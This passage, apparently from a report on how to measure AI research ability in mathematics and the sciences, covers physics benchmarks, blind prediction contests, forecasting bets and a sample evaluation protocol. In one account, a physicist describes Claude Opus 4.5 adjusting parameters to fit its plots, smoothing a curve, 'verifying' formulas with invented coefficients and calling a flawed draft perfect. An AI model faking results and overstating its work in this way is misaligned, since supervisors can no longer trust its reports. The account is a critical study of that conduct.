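Feng and colleagues publish "human-AI interaction cards" that list who did what, in order, and link to the full prompts and outputs. When the AI's contribution was essential, they suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain its main new ideas. King asks that every scientific claim come with a machine-readable record of the evidence, the reasons for each experiment, the remaining uncertainty, and which contributions came from people and which from machines.

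To grade the two Millennium results with any confidence, outsiders would need:

- every prompt and reply, with the time, to find out who first mentioned each important idea
- every decision to redirect, combine or stop a run, with the reason
- the failed and abandoned runs, especially those with less human guidance
- the drafts between the AI's first proof and the released version, so that repairs are visible
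- a list of the training data and other material the system could have learned from

The most useful evidence for the Riemann proof would be the exchange in which the chain of theta lifts first came up. The grade of C stands if Alpöge proposed it, but the proof would be closer to an A if Claude did. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, too many for anyone to read, but a search could find where the main idea first appeared and the prompt that came before it.

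Failed runs can show whether the guidance was necessary, and a fresh run would be better evidence still. Feng and colleagues gave the prompts behind their five papers to Deep Think, an older Gemini system, running on the same underlying model as Aletheia. Deep Think reproduced the AI's contribution to three papers but failed on the eigenweights and on the more important part of the particle paper, so Aletheia's extra machinery probably mattered for those two. OpenAI could restart its agents with only the Navier–Stokes problem, without the Euler solution or the shared ideas. If they succeeded several times, the case for an A would be strong. A few failures would be less informative, because the original success may have been lucky.

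Settling the dispute with Buckmaster requires different evidence, since a log of the agents' messages can't show where a model learned something. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had copied published Erdős solutions, but they accept that it could have absorbed them indirectly during training. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's training data could search for text derived from the pair's drafts without making those drafts public.

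Even complete computer records would miss some of the human's thinking. A mathematician might read an AI's failed attempt in the evening and think of the right approach the next morning. The log would contain the failed attempt and the mathematician's next message, but only the mathematician could say whether the attempt had led to the idea. Feng and colleagues would grade the result H if the AI had only provided inspiration, even if the research would never have happened without it.

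## Measuring research ability in physics and the laboratory sciences

A proof is valid no matter who found it, so mathematicians can accept a result while they argue about credit. Physicists and laboratory scientists have no equally clear test of correctness. No program can check whether a theorist was right to ignore an effect, and no chain of deductions can establish that a theory describes the world. Experiments can test a theory, but they take time and money. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters didn't find it until 2012, using a collider that cost billions of dollars.

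### Judgement in place of proof

According to *Theoretical physics benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians try to establish exact, general statements, while theoretical physicists mostly make narrower, approximate ones. Physicists also leave out details that barely affect the numbers, and often can't say rigorously how large the error is. One of their most common techniques, perturbation theory, starts from a simple answer and adds a series of corrections that often doesn't converge.

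For example, take the series 1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + 24x⁴ − …, in which the nth correction has size n! × xⁿ. If x is 0.1, the corrections shrink until the ninth and tenth, which are both about 0.0004, and then they grow. The thirtieth is about 265. If you stop near the smallest correction, you get close to 0.9156, the value of the integral that the series approximates. If you add 30 corrections, you get about 200.

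Theorists usually have no exact value to compare with, so they use the size of the next correction in the series as a rough estimate of the error. This estimate can mislead them, because some physical effects contribute exactly zero to every term. Knowing when such effects matter takes experience.

Proof assistants can still help with the mathematics inside a theory. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) mentions that Joseph Tooby-Smith translated a result about a theory with extra Higgs particles into Lean and found an error in the original literature. But only an experiment can show whether those particles exist.

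### What "professional physicist" would cover

A theorist's job includes much more than calculating. Chung and colleagues think one of its most important steps is to establish why a question matters and then organise a series of hard calculations to answer it. They add that research questions often differ from classroom questions in their novelty and their connections to existing knowledge, rather than in how hard the reasoning is.

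Physicists disagree about how long asking good questions will remain a human task. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reports on a session at an American Physical Society meeting in March. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, said that asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist and is so far "100% our domain". Matthew Schwartz, a theorist at Harvard University, predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Yet both thought that AI might learn to ask good questions in the next decade.

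An experimenter also needs manual skill and knowledge that nobody has written down. Schwartz describes physicists reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber to tighten a steel flange by feel, and he expects experiments to rely on human labour for the foreseeable future. Large experiments also make a professional level harder to define. Thousands of physicists work on each of the biggest detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, and none of them could run the whole experiment alone. A system would match one of these professionals if it could do one person's share of the work.

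Robots have done some experimental work for years. King and his colleagues built Adam, a robot that studied which genes do what in yeast. Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. It completed a full cycle of research, but on a narrow question and with equipment that people had set up.

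### TPBench and CritPt

Benchmarks for physics so far mostly test calculation. TPBench has 57 problems, mainly in cosmology and high-energy theory. They range from undergraduate exercises to 11 research-level problems, each of which could be a non-trivial step in a published paper. A model has to give its final answer as a short Python function, so that the program checking it can accept different forms of the same formula, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

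When the project began, the best available model was GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and it solved almost nothing beyond undergraduate level. By January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini models could solve about half of the advanced graduate problems and a few of the research ones. The models made many algebraic mistakes, and encouraging them to check their algebra with Python barely helped. Logical errors were harder for people to deal with, because experts often had to work through a problem in detail to spot one.

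CritPt covers more of physics. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) reports that more than 50 physicists drew on their own research to write the benchmark's 71 challenges, and divided them into 190 smaller checkpoints. Each challenge is about as hard as a warm-up project for a junior graduate student. Some are based on failed trials or tedious intermediate calculations that researchers rarely publish. Epoch AI says experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge.

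The writers had to make the answers hard to guess. Many physical quantities come out as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details of the system, so they asked for quantities that do depend on the details, such as a number to several decimal places. When they couldn't avoid a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if every answer was right. A script grades the answers, allowing for equivalent formulas and physically unimportant rounding errors. The experimental challenges cover only designing and interpreting experiments, since a model can't operate the equipment.

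#### A sample problem

The one challenge with a public solution is about quantum computers, which store information in qubits that noise easily corrupts. Four physical qubits protect two qubits' worth of information, and a check detects some of the errors. For any noise level p, the solver has to find the fidelity F, the probability that a result is uncorrupted if it passes the check. This means sorting about a million combinations of errors.

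The correct formula gives a fidelity of about 0.99993 when p is 0.01 and 0.99973 when p is 0.02. Doubling the noise makes undetected corruption about four times as likely, because corruption goes undetected only when at least two errors occur.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave this problem to Gemini 3 Flash 40 times, and the model solved it twice. It usually answered F = 1, which would mean that noise never does undetected harm. In one run, it produced a formula that gives a probability of 25 when there is no noise. A physicist would reject both answers without repeating the calculation.

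Sanity checks like these are the nearest thing theorists have to Lean's kernel. They can test whether the units match, energy is conserved, or the answer is sensible in a simple case. Failing a check proves an answer wrong, but a wrong answer can still pass. Hugging Face built a harness, physics-intern, in which one component lists the checks and others calculate, review and criticise. With this harness, the same model solved the problem in all 20 runs.

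#### Scores up to late 2026

The latest figures come from *CritPt Benchmark*, a results page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. AnotherWrapper's *CritPt* (2026), which lists scores beside models' prices, includes some figures from October.

| Date | Model | Extra help | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | None | 4.0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Code and web search | 11.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
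| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | None | 9.1% | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 17.7% | Hugging Face |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | physics-intern | 31.4% | Hugging Face |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | None | 30.6% | Hugging Face |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None | 31.7% | AnotherWrapper |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | None | 35.7% | Artificial Analysis |

The best score without a harness rose from 4.0% to 30.6% in about eight months, then by only five points over the next six months. The private test set has 70 problems, so five points is three or four problems. Astra's result is striking because the same model had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 in September.

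This doesn't necessarily mean that AI is much worse at physics than at mathematics. FrontierMath lets models run code, while Artificial Analysis ran the original CritPt without a harness, and the table shows how much extra help can matter. Faulty stored answers could also hold the scores down, as they did on FrontierMath. CritPt now has a revised set of problems, CritPt v2, which Artificial Analysis runs with a tool for executing code, so results on the two versions shouldn't go on the same trend line. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes five attempts at each of 70 problems, with a hard subset of 40.

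An average score also doesn't show how reliably a model solves each problem. The Decoder reports that Zhu and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right in at least four of five attempts, and that performance collapsed. The drop is partly arithmetic. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt passes the stricter test only about 19% of the time, and one with an 80% chance passes about 74%. A researcher who can't easily check the answers needs a model that does well on the stricter measure.

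Even a perfect score on CritPt would show only that a model could do well-defined starter projects. FrontierPhysics, a newer benchmark that Artificial Analysis also runs, comes closer to testing the rest of a researcher's job. Agents have to review the literature, run simulations or analyses, and submit a manuscript with their results.

### A second-year student's project

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation to test how far a model could get with a whole paper. He describes the work on Anthropic's website. He chose the kind of project he would give a second-year graduate student, with established methods, a clear goal and an answer he was confident he could work out himself.

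The project concerned collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, positrons, which produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray. It is 0 for two narrow jets in opposite directions and at most 0.75 for three particles. The predicted distribution has a kink at 0.75, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations fail. Physicists handle this with resummation, which adds up the most troublesome parts of all the corrections at once instead of taking the corrections one at a time.

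Schwartz first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude, GPT and Gemini models draw up a plan with 102 tasks. He allowed himself to give Claude text instructions but not to edit its files or paste in his own calculations. Three days later, Claude had a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, and in the days that followed, he found serious problems:

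- Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots match, instead of looking for the underlying mistake.
- It had left out a source of uncertainty that looked too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.
- It "verified" formulas using coefficients that it had invented.
- It had asserted, without deriving it, that one effect grew in proportion to the energy of the radiation, when the effect depended on the square of a momentum.
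- It had copied the paper's central formula from a different physical system, so everything that followed from it was wrong.

Schwartz didn't notice the faulty formula straight away, and needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. After he told Claude which part to derive again, Claude corrected it. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms. The final plot, which he believes is correct, looks similar to the one Claude had faked. A plot that looked as expected was therefore very weak evidence that the physics was right.

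Schwartz concluded that the model was at the level of a second-year student. He estimated that the project would have taken him and a student one to two years, or three to five months if he had worked alone. With Claude it took two weeks, which is roughly 6 to 11 times as fast as working alone. The times without Claude are his guesses about projects that never happened, and the comparison comes from one problem he picked because it suited the model. Anthropic also had an interest in publishing a favourable account, though this one openly describes Claude's mistakes.

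The comparison with a student is useful but hides how uneven Claude's abilities are. Once Schwartz had told it which standard cross-checks to do, Claude did them in about five minutes, while each might take a student two weeks. But he says no graduate student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect.

Schwartz placed the models at first-year level in August 2025 and second-year level in December, and he expects them to reach the level of a PhD or postdoctoral researcher around March 2027. If they kept advancing one student year every four months, they would gain almost four more years by then. But Schwartz says that later projects depend on choosing a direction, and he thinks models lack "taste", the sense of which ideas might lead somewhere. There is no particular reason to expect taste to improve at the same rate as technical skill.

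### What the Yang–Mills proof changes for physicists

A committee of physicists checked the formal statement of OpenAI's proof of Yang–Mills existence for errors. The proof matters much more to mathematicians than to most physicists, who already trusted the theory. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone" but was unlikely to change how physicists work.

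Witten thinks a proof of the mass gap would be different. The mass gap is the claim that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Computer simulations already support this claim, so physicists would gain more from an explanation than from extra certainty. Witten says a proof might help explain why quarks bind together to form protons and neutrons.

Witten also guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off". The existence proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap.

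### Blind prediction

Empirical scientists can sometimes test a system on questions that experiments can settle but whose answers nobody has published. The best-known example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. The organisers collect the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just determined or soon will. Teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

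The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as possible, then find the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages.

In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental methods. DeepMind announced "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". Moult was slightly more careful, telling Nature that "in some sense the problem is solved".

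The result was so good that the organisers worried about cheating. According to the journal Science, the assessor Andrei Lupas set an extra challenge, a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for ten years. The answer could not have been leaked, because nobody knew it yet. Lupas used AlphaFold's prediction to interpret his experimental data and quickly found the structure.

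The problem that AlphaFold 2 had largely solved was to predict the static shape of a single protein chain from its sequence. Even there, about a third of its predictions scored below 90. Biologists still couldn't reliably predict:

- how a chain folds, step by step
- the different shapes that many proteins switch between
- the behaviour of proteins, or parts of them, that have no stable shape
- how a mutation changes a protein's stability or function
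- how proteins fit together with one another and with drugs

AlphaFold 3 later made progress on the last of these. But a system that predicts protein structures well doesn't necessarily do well on related molecules. When CASP added RNA in 2022, groups of human experts did better than the deep-learning systems. DeepMind's announcement was justified for the problem CASP had defined, but two years later contestants still had much left to solve.

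CASP's design would suit other fields in which experimenters are about to measure something anyway. AI systems could predict the results of particle searches, the properties of new materials or the outcomes of drug trials. The organisers would need to compare each system with a simple guess, because if 95% of searches for new particles find nothing, a program that always predicts "nothing" will be right 95% of the time.

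Blind prediction also leaves out much of research. King points out that people give a predictive model its problem, its training data and its measure of success. AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and people had already decided that protein shapes were worth predicting.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that requires more originality. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before a certain date, such as 1911, and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Scientists already know the right answer, so they wouldn't have to wait for an experiment to check the model's.

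A program could check some of the model's predictions without understanding its theory. In general relativity, a planet's closest point to the Sun moves forward on each orbit by an angle (in radians) of

6πGM ÷ (ac²(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's average radius (half its long axis) and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds.

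Astronomers already knew about those 43 arcseconds in 1911, so a model could invent a theory to fit them. The astronomer Asaph Hall had shown in 1894 that changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for them. Correctly predicting how much the Sun bends starlight would be better evidence, because astronomers didn't measure that until 1919. General relativity predicts 1.75 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun, about twice what Einstein had predicted in 1911. If one theory from the model gave both numbers correctly, the match would probably not be due to lucky fitting.

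The hard part is keeping later knowledge out of the test. A scanned book from 1905 can have a modern preface, and a cataloguing error can give a later text too early a date. The prompt can also give away too much. "Find a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time" contains most of the idea, and even "improve on Newton's theory of gravity" reveals which of many puzzles was worth pursuing. If the model produced 1,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have supplied much of the judgement.

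A model trained only on old texts also has much less to learn from. Ranke-4B, a family of small historical language models, includes one trained only on texts up to 1913. Its developers used 80 billion tokens, while modern models are often trained on many trillions. A failure might therefore show only that the model had too little training data to reason well.

Passing would be strong evidence of exceptional ability. Failing would be almost no evidence that a system was below a professional level, because nearly all of the thousands of physicists who had access to the same publications in 1911 would have failed too. A set of less famous discoveries, with several cut-off dates, would be more useful for measuring ordinary professional work. It would still have to leave out discoveries such as radioactivity, which a model couldn't have deduced from publications because Henri Becquerel came across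 it while experimenting with uranium salts and photographic plates.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist at Sony, proposed in 2016 that researchers try to build an AI system capable of a Nobel-worthy discovery. His later version, the Nobel Turing Challenge, sets a deadline of 2050 for a highly autonomous system whose work people couldn't distinguish from that of the best human scientists. "Turing" refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

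King thinks progress is ahead of schedule. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the AI system AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold doesn't meet the challenge, because people chose the problem and designed the system specifically to solve it. By King's distinction, it is a predictive model rather than an autonomous scientist.

A Nobel Prize is also a slow and indirect measure. The physicists who predicted the Higgs boson waited 49 years for theirs, so an AI system could make a worthy discovery in 2045 and still not have been recognized by 2050. The Nobel committees give the science prizes to people, so somebody else would have to decide whether an AI system's work merited a prize.

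Kitano's requirement that judges can't tell the difference is more practical for everyday testing. Referees could grade a mixture of research plans or papers by people and AI systems, all by the same standard, without knowing which were which. This would remove some of the bias for or against AI, but it wouldn't show that the work was correct, since referees can miss errors.

### Research judged by the people who know it best

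In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the unpublished research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Machine learning suits such a test because its experiments run on computers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol.

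This is much closer to professional work than a benchmark problem is, because the agents had to turn a question into a convincing study. The original authors are good judges of that because they know the obvious mistakes, but they may favour their own approach, so it would help to add outside referees. The biggest limitation is the small number of cases. A system that fails both times could still have a true success rate as high as 84%, based on the same kind of 95% interval as for First Proof. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

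Laboratory discoveries are harder to judge, partly because much of the important information is unpublished. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. (Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things.) The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

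Further experiments can establish whether the enzymes work as described, but not who made the discovery. If Claude started from the group's findings, it may still have noticed something the researchers had missed, or mostly restated their work. To find out, an independent reviewer would need the same kinds of records as for the two Millennium results, along with the group's earlier laboratory notes.

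## Writing a milestone that can be judged

People arguing about a result after it is announced can each pick the standard that suits them. Wording a milestone in advance prevents this, as long as the wording covers what actually happens. Before 2026, several people had written mathematical milestones as survey questions, bets and forecasting questions. But a result can meet a milestone's literal requirements without settling what its writers wanted to find out.

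### Two survey questions

The research group AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers about when AI will be able to do various tasks. One task is to routinely and autonomously prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", coming up with the theorems as well as the proofs. In 2016 the researchers gave this an even chance of happening by about 2059 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018). In the 2023 survey, the date was about 2045 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The 2023 survey also included solving long-standing problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which the researchers expected to take until about 2050.

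Under the surveys' instructions, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, so cost and public access don't matter. The item on long-standing problems doesn't rule out human help either. The Riemann proof therefore satisfies it, about 24 years early. The unit distance disproof arguably satisfied it in May, since the item gives a Millennium problem only as an example.

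The survey item on publishable theorems probably remains unmet because its last requirement is that the system find its own theorems. OpenAI's October release may well contain many results good enough for top journals, but the company supplied the problems.

The researchers had expected AI to prove routine theorems five years before it solved the famous problem. That order makes sense for people, but it was a poor guide to systems with uneven abilities.

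### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

In March 2025, Daniel Litt made fun of inflated AI predictions on social media, and the discussion led to a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who had helped to create FrontierMath. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money:

- By March 2030, AI can write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025.
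- It works autonomously, without detailed guidance relevant to the research.
- It spends at most $100,000 on computing per paper, with no adjustment for inflation.
- Litt decides whether it has succeeded.

Besiroglu put up $250 against Litt's $750, so he would gain on average if the chance of success was above 25%. Litt still thought 25% was about right, or a little low, when he spoke to Epoch AI in January 2026. By February he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and he conceded in early August.

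The bet is therefore settled, although nobody had met its terms. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* quotes Litt as saying "it still has not happened", though he expected it very soon. OpenAI's ten August results had helped change his mind about the pace of progress. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now calls "definitely not true". He thinks the models' vast knowledge makes up for human skills they still lack, and that their best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. The bet was meant to find out when AI would be better than top mathematicians at research in general, and by his account it wasn't yet.

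After the autumn's results, it is harder to say whether the bet's literal terms have been met. OpenAI's October release included a proof in number theory, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the average computing cost was probably far below $100,000. Whether this is enough depends on how good Litt judges such papers to be and whether the model can keep producing them. Litt allowed one exception to the rule about repeated success, for an AI that "autonomously proves the Riemann hypothesis or something". Alpöge's proof would have settled the bet on its own if Litt had left out the word "autonomously", but it doesn't clearly qualify because Alpöge says he devised the plan himself.

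The cost rule also left unclear whether failed runs counted. One trader asked Besiroglu whether it would be enough for a few runs out of several thousand to succeed, or whether the average cost per paper had to stay under the limit. Suppose a company makes 1,000 runs at $100,000 each and ten produce an *Annals*-quality paper. Every successful run is within budget, but with the failed runs included, the average cost is $10 million per paper.

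Litt promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases, such as a system that writes great papers in only some parts of number theory. This tie-breaking rule makes a judge with money at stake easier to trust. Litt also lost a simpler bet, at even odds. thezvi reports that Matt Schwartz won $200 by betting in December 2024 that there would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. With that wording, nobody had to work out what Claude had contributed.

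### Forecasting questions

Forecasting sites settle each question by its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* has four possible outcomes: a proof by people, a proof by AI, a joint proof, or no proof. In October 2025, traders put the chance of a joint proof at 8% and of no proof at 86%. By February 2026, the figures were 20% and 75%.

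Alpöge and Claude's work looks like a joint proof, but it doesn't yet satisfy the rules, which require peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, because Alpöge has released only Lean code. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a rival 900-page draft, written without AI. He says it is far from ready, but if he corrected it and a journal published it before anyone published a paper on Alpöge's proof, "pure human effort" would have a good claim to win under these rules. Requiring publication makes sense as a guard against false proofs, but the rule's writers probably didn't foresee a proof that experts would trust before anybody had written it up.

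Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* deals with this better by separating the date of a proof from the date of its acceptance. The first valid proof made public decides the answer, and the question can stay open while experts check the proof. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so his release points to "no". The rule would also keep a company from claiming a date for a proof it was still withholding, as OpenAI withheld its Yang–Mills proof for part of the autumn.

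Other questions are attempts to define superhuman ability. Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* requires a publicly available AI system, working alone, to have a better chance of solving a typical nontrivial open conjecture in a fixed time than "a human mathematician" without AI. Most of the year's famous results don't count because they came from unreleased models.

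But a fairly weak system could satisfy these rules. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since released, solved two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, with at most 72 hours for each. A typical mathematician given the same time might well solve none. If so, the AI's 3% success rate would beat the mathematician's 0%, although the title describes an AI better than every human. The rules should have required a comparison with the best specialists.

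A 2025 question on Manifold is much stricter. It requires AI to be able to solve any problem that fits on one sheet of paper and that a team of Fields medallists can solve. The AI must also be cheaper and faster than people, but it needn't be available to the public or good at choosing questions. The writer foresaw a system that "cracks a famous open problem" but still fails at problems people can do. In that case, the test is whether a person with the same abilities would be the greatest mathematician, or at least the greatest problem-solving prodigy, of all time. AI hasn't met the literal requirement, because even the best system in First Proof's October batch failed to solve a problem that its human contributors had solved. The fallback test is closer to what people want to know but much more open to argument.

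AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* takes the opposite approach, with a concrete challenge to find one problem that its author can solve and no leading model can. In December 2025, he estimated a 67% chance that no such problem would turn up. The challenge is easy to judge because one example settles it. But the result depends on how hard people look, and a single odd failure is weak evidence about a system that is better on nearly everything else.

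#### What the forecasts missed

Forecasters were wrong about the timing even when the wording was clear. Just before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the proof in 2035, according to thezvi, and in July they had put it in the 2040s. In October, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, as Hindustan Times reports. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, told the Forecasting Research Institute there was only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

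In January, Litt told Epoch AI that there was about a 15% chance of a Riemann proof within ten years. He also predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously in that time. The Riemann proof doesn't refute the second prediction, since Alpöge supplied part of the approach. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result might refute it, but only if the proof holds and the staff's guidance wasn't essential.

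If a forecasting question resolved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded a prize, it would probably have to stay open until at least December 2028, and forecasters would also have to predict how long publication takes.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had succeeded. *Research acceleration*, its account of the milestone, defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. It says the system works under human direction and "people still set our research priorities".

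The evidence is OpenAI's own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The definition allows this, since a system under human direction can get help, as human interns do, but the definition doesn't limit how much. OpenAI could still say it had met the milestone if people stepped in on nine tasks out of ten.

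The figure also covers only successful tasks. If the agents tried 100 tasks and completed 60, 33 of them with help, they would have completed 27 on their own. Their success rate without help would be 27%, not 45%. If the four to eight hours are the agents' running time, they can't be compared directly with a researcher's "few days."

The system may well be useful, and the milestone had a deadline, but OpenAI defined the milestone, took the measurements and announced the result. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders could more easily judge whether OpenAI has met that target if it published a maximum rate of human intervention and named an independent judge beforehand.

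The verdicts below apply to the results up to early December 2026.

| Milestone | Letter satisfied? | Purpose satisfied? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: top-journal theorems | Probably not | Partly | The system must generate the theorems |
| Survey: long-standing problems | Yes | Yes | No rule against human help |
| Litt–Besiroglu bet | Unclear; Litt conceded | No | Repeated success, judged by Litt |
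| Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | Not yet | Yes, as a joint proof | Journal publication |
| Better than every human at theorems | Arguable | Not shown | Comparison with "a human mathematician" |
| Any problem Fields medallists can solve | No | No | Very few exceptions allowed |
| OpenAI's research intern | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Partly | No limit on human intervention |

### An illustrative protocol

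The protocol below shows how someone could make "professional mathematician level" specific enough to test. It is only an illustration, and nobody has run it. It uses the sampled-task reading and fills in Tao's blanks with these sample numbers:

| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| Tasks | 120, with 20 from each of six branches of mathematics |
| Source of tasks | A random draw from logs of research tasks that working mathematicians keep for a month |
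| Human group | 120 specialists, each doing one task in their own field |
| Conditions | Five working days, with the same papers and mathematical software; no AI for the human group |
| Cost ceiling | $2,000 of computing per task, including retries and failed work |
| Human input to the AI | None after the task starts; staff log every action, and any help counts as a failure |
| Attempts | One per task, all published; crashes count as failures |
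| Referees | Two specialists per solution, who don't know whether it came from a person or the AI |
| Pass mark | The AI solves at most 11 fewer tasks than the human group, and at least 7 of the 20 in every branch |

The organisers publish the rules and an encrypted list of the tasks before anyone starts. Unlike First Proof, they keep tasks that are easy for existing models, because easy tasks are part of the job. The mathematicians who supply the tasks keep them away from commercial AI services until the test is over, to prevent a dispute like the one between Buckmaster and OpenAI over whether a model had learned from private drafts.

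The cost ceiling is roughly what an employer pays for five days of a junior researcher's time, including overheads. A system can use a harness with thousands of agents if it stays within that limit. The ban on human input lets outsiders check whether the system was autonomous.

Referees use First Proof's pass standard, and a third referee decides if the first two disagree. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports such a disagreement over Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which seemed to solve six of the ten problems in the first batch. Experts disagreed about one of the proofs, so its score could have been five or six. The organisers also wait 90 days before announcing a verdict, to give people time to find mistakes like those in some of OpenAI's October papers.

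To test whether the disguise works, the organisers ask the referees to guess who wrote each solution. If the referees are right much more than half the time, the organisers should report that with the results.

#### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the organisers only want to distinguish a system that solves 50% of such tasks from one that solves 70%. The table shows how often each system would reach a fixed passing score if the tasks are independent.

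| Tasks | Score needed | 50% system passes | 70% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 65% |
| 30 | 19 | 10% | 84% |
| 50 | 31 | 6% | 92% |
| 70 | 43 | 4% | 95% |
| 100 | 60 | 3% | 99% |

With ten tasks, the weaker system passes about one time in six and the stronger one fails about one time in three. About 70 tasks are enough to keep both error rates near or below 5%.

A human comparison group raises the number, because luck affects the human score as well. If specialists solve 70% of the 120 tasks and the AI's true rate is 50%, the AI will finish 24 tasks behind on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much that gap typically varies, is

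√(120 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)) ≈ 7.4 tasks.

The AI would therefore pass, by finishing within 11 tasks of the specialists, slightly less than 5% of the time. An AI that matched the specialists' 70% would pass about 95% of the time. These figures are approximate and probably a little pessimistic, since tasks that are hard for people may also be hard for the AI, which would make the gap between their scores vary less.

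An AI with a true success rate of 60% would pass about half the time. Any pass mark will have some borderline cases, but using more tasks would narrow the borderline range.

Requiring at least 7 out of 20 in each branch prevents a system from passing by doing well only in combinatorics. A system that solves 70% of tasks in every branch would almost never miss that minimum, while one that solves only 10% of the tasks in some branch would reach it there about once in 400 tests.

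The organisers also need to limit the number of entries. If a company enters ten versions of a weak system, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each company should therefore name one version beforehand, and a pass should apply only to that version.

Paying the human group for 600 working days on the tasks would cost over £120,000, even at a postdoctoral researcher's salary. Referees would also have to write at least 480 reports, several times as many as First Proof's second batch needed.

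#### What the protocol misses

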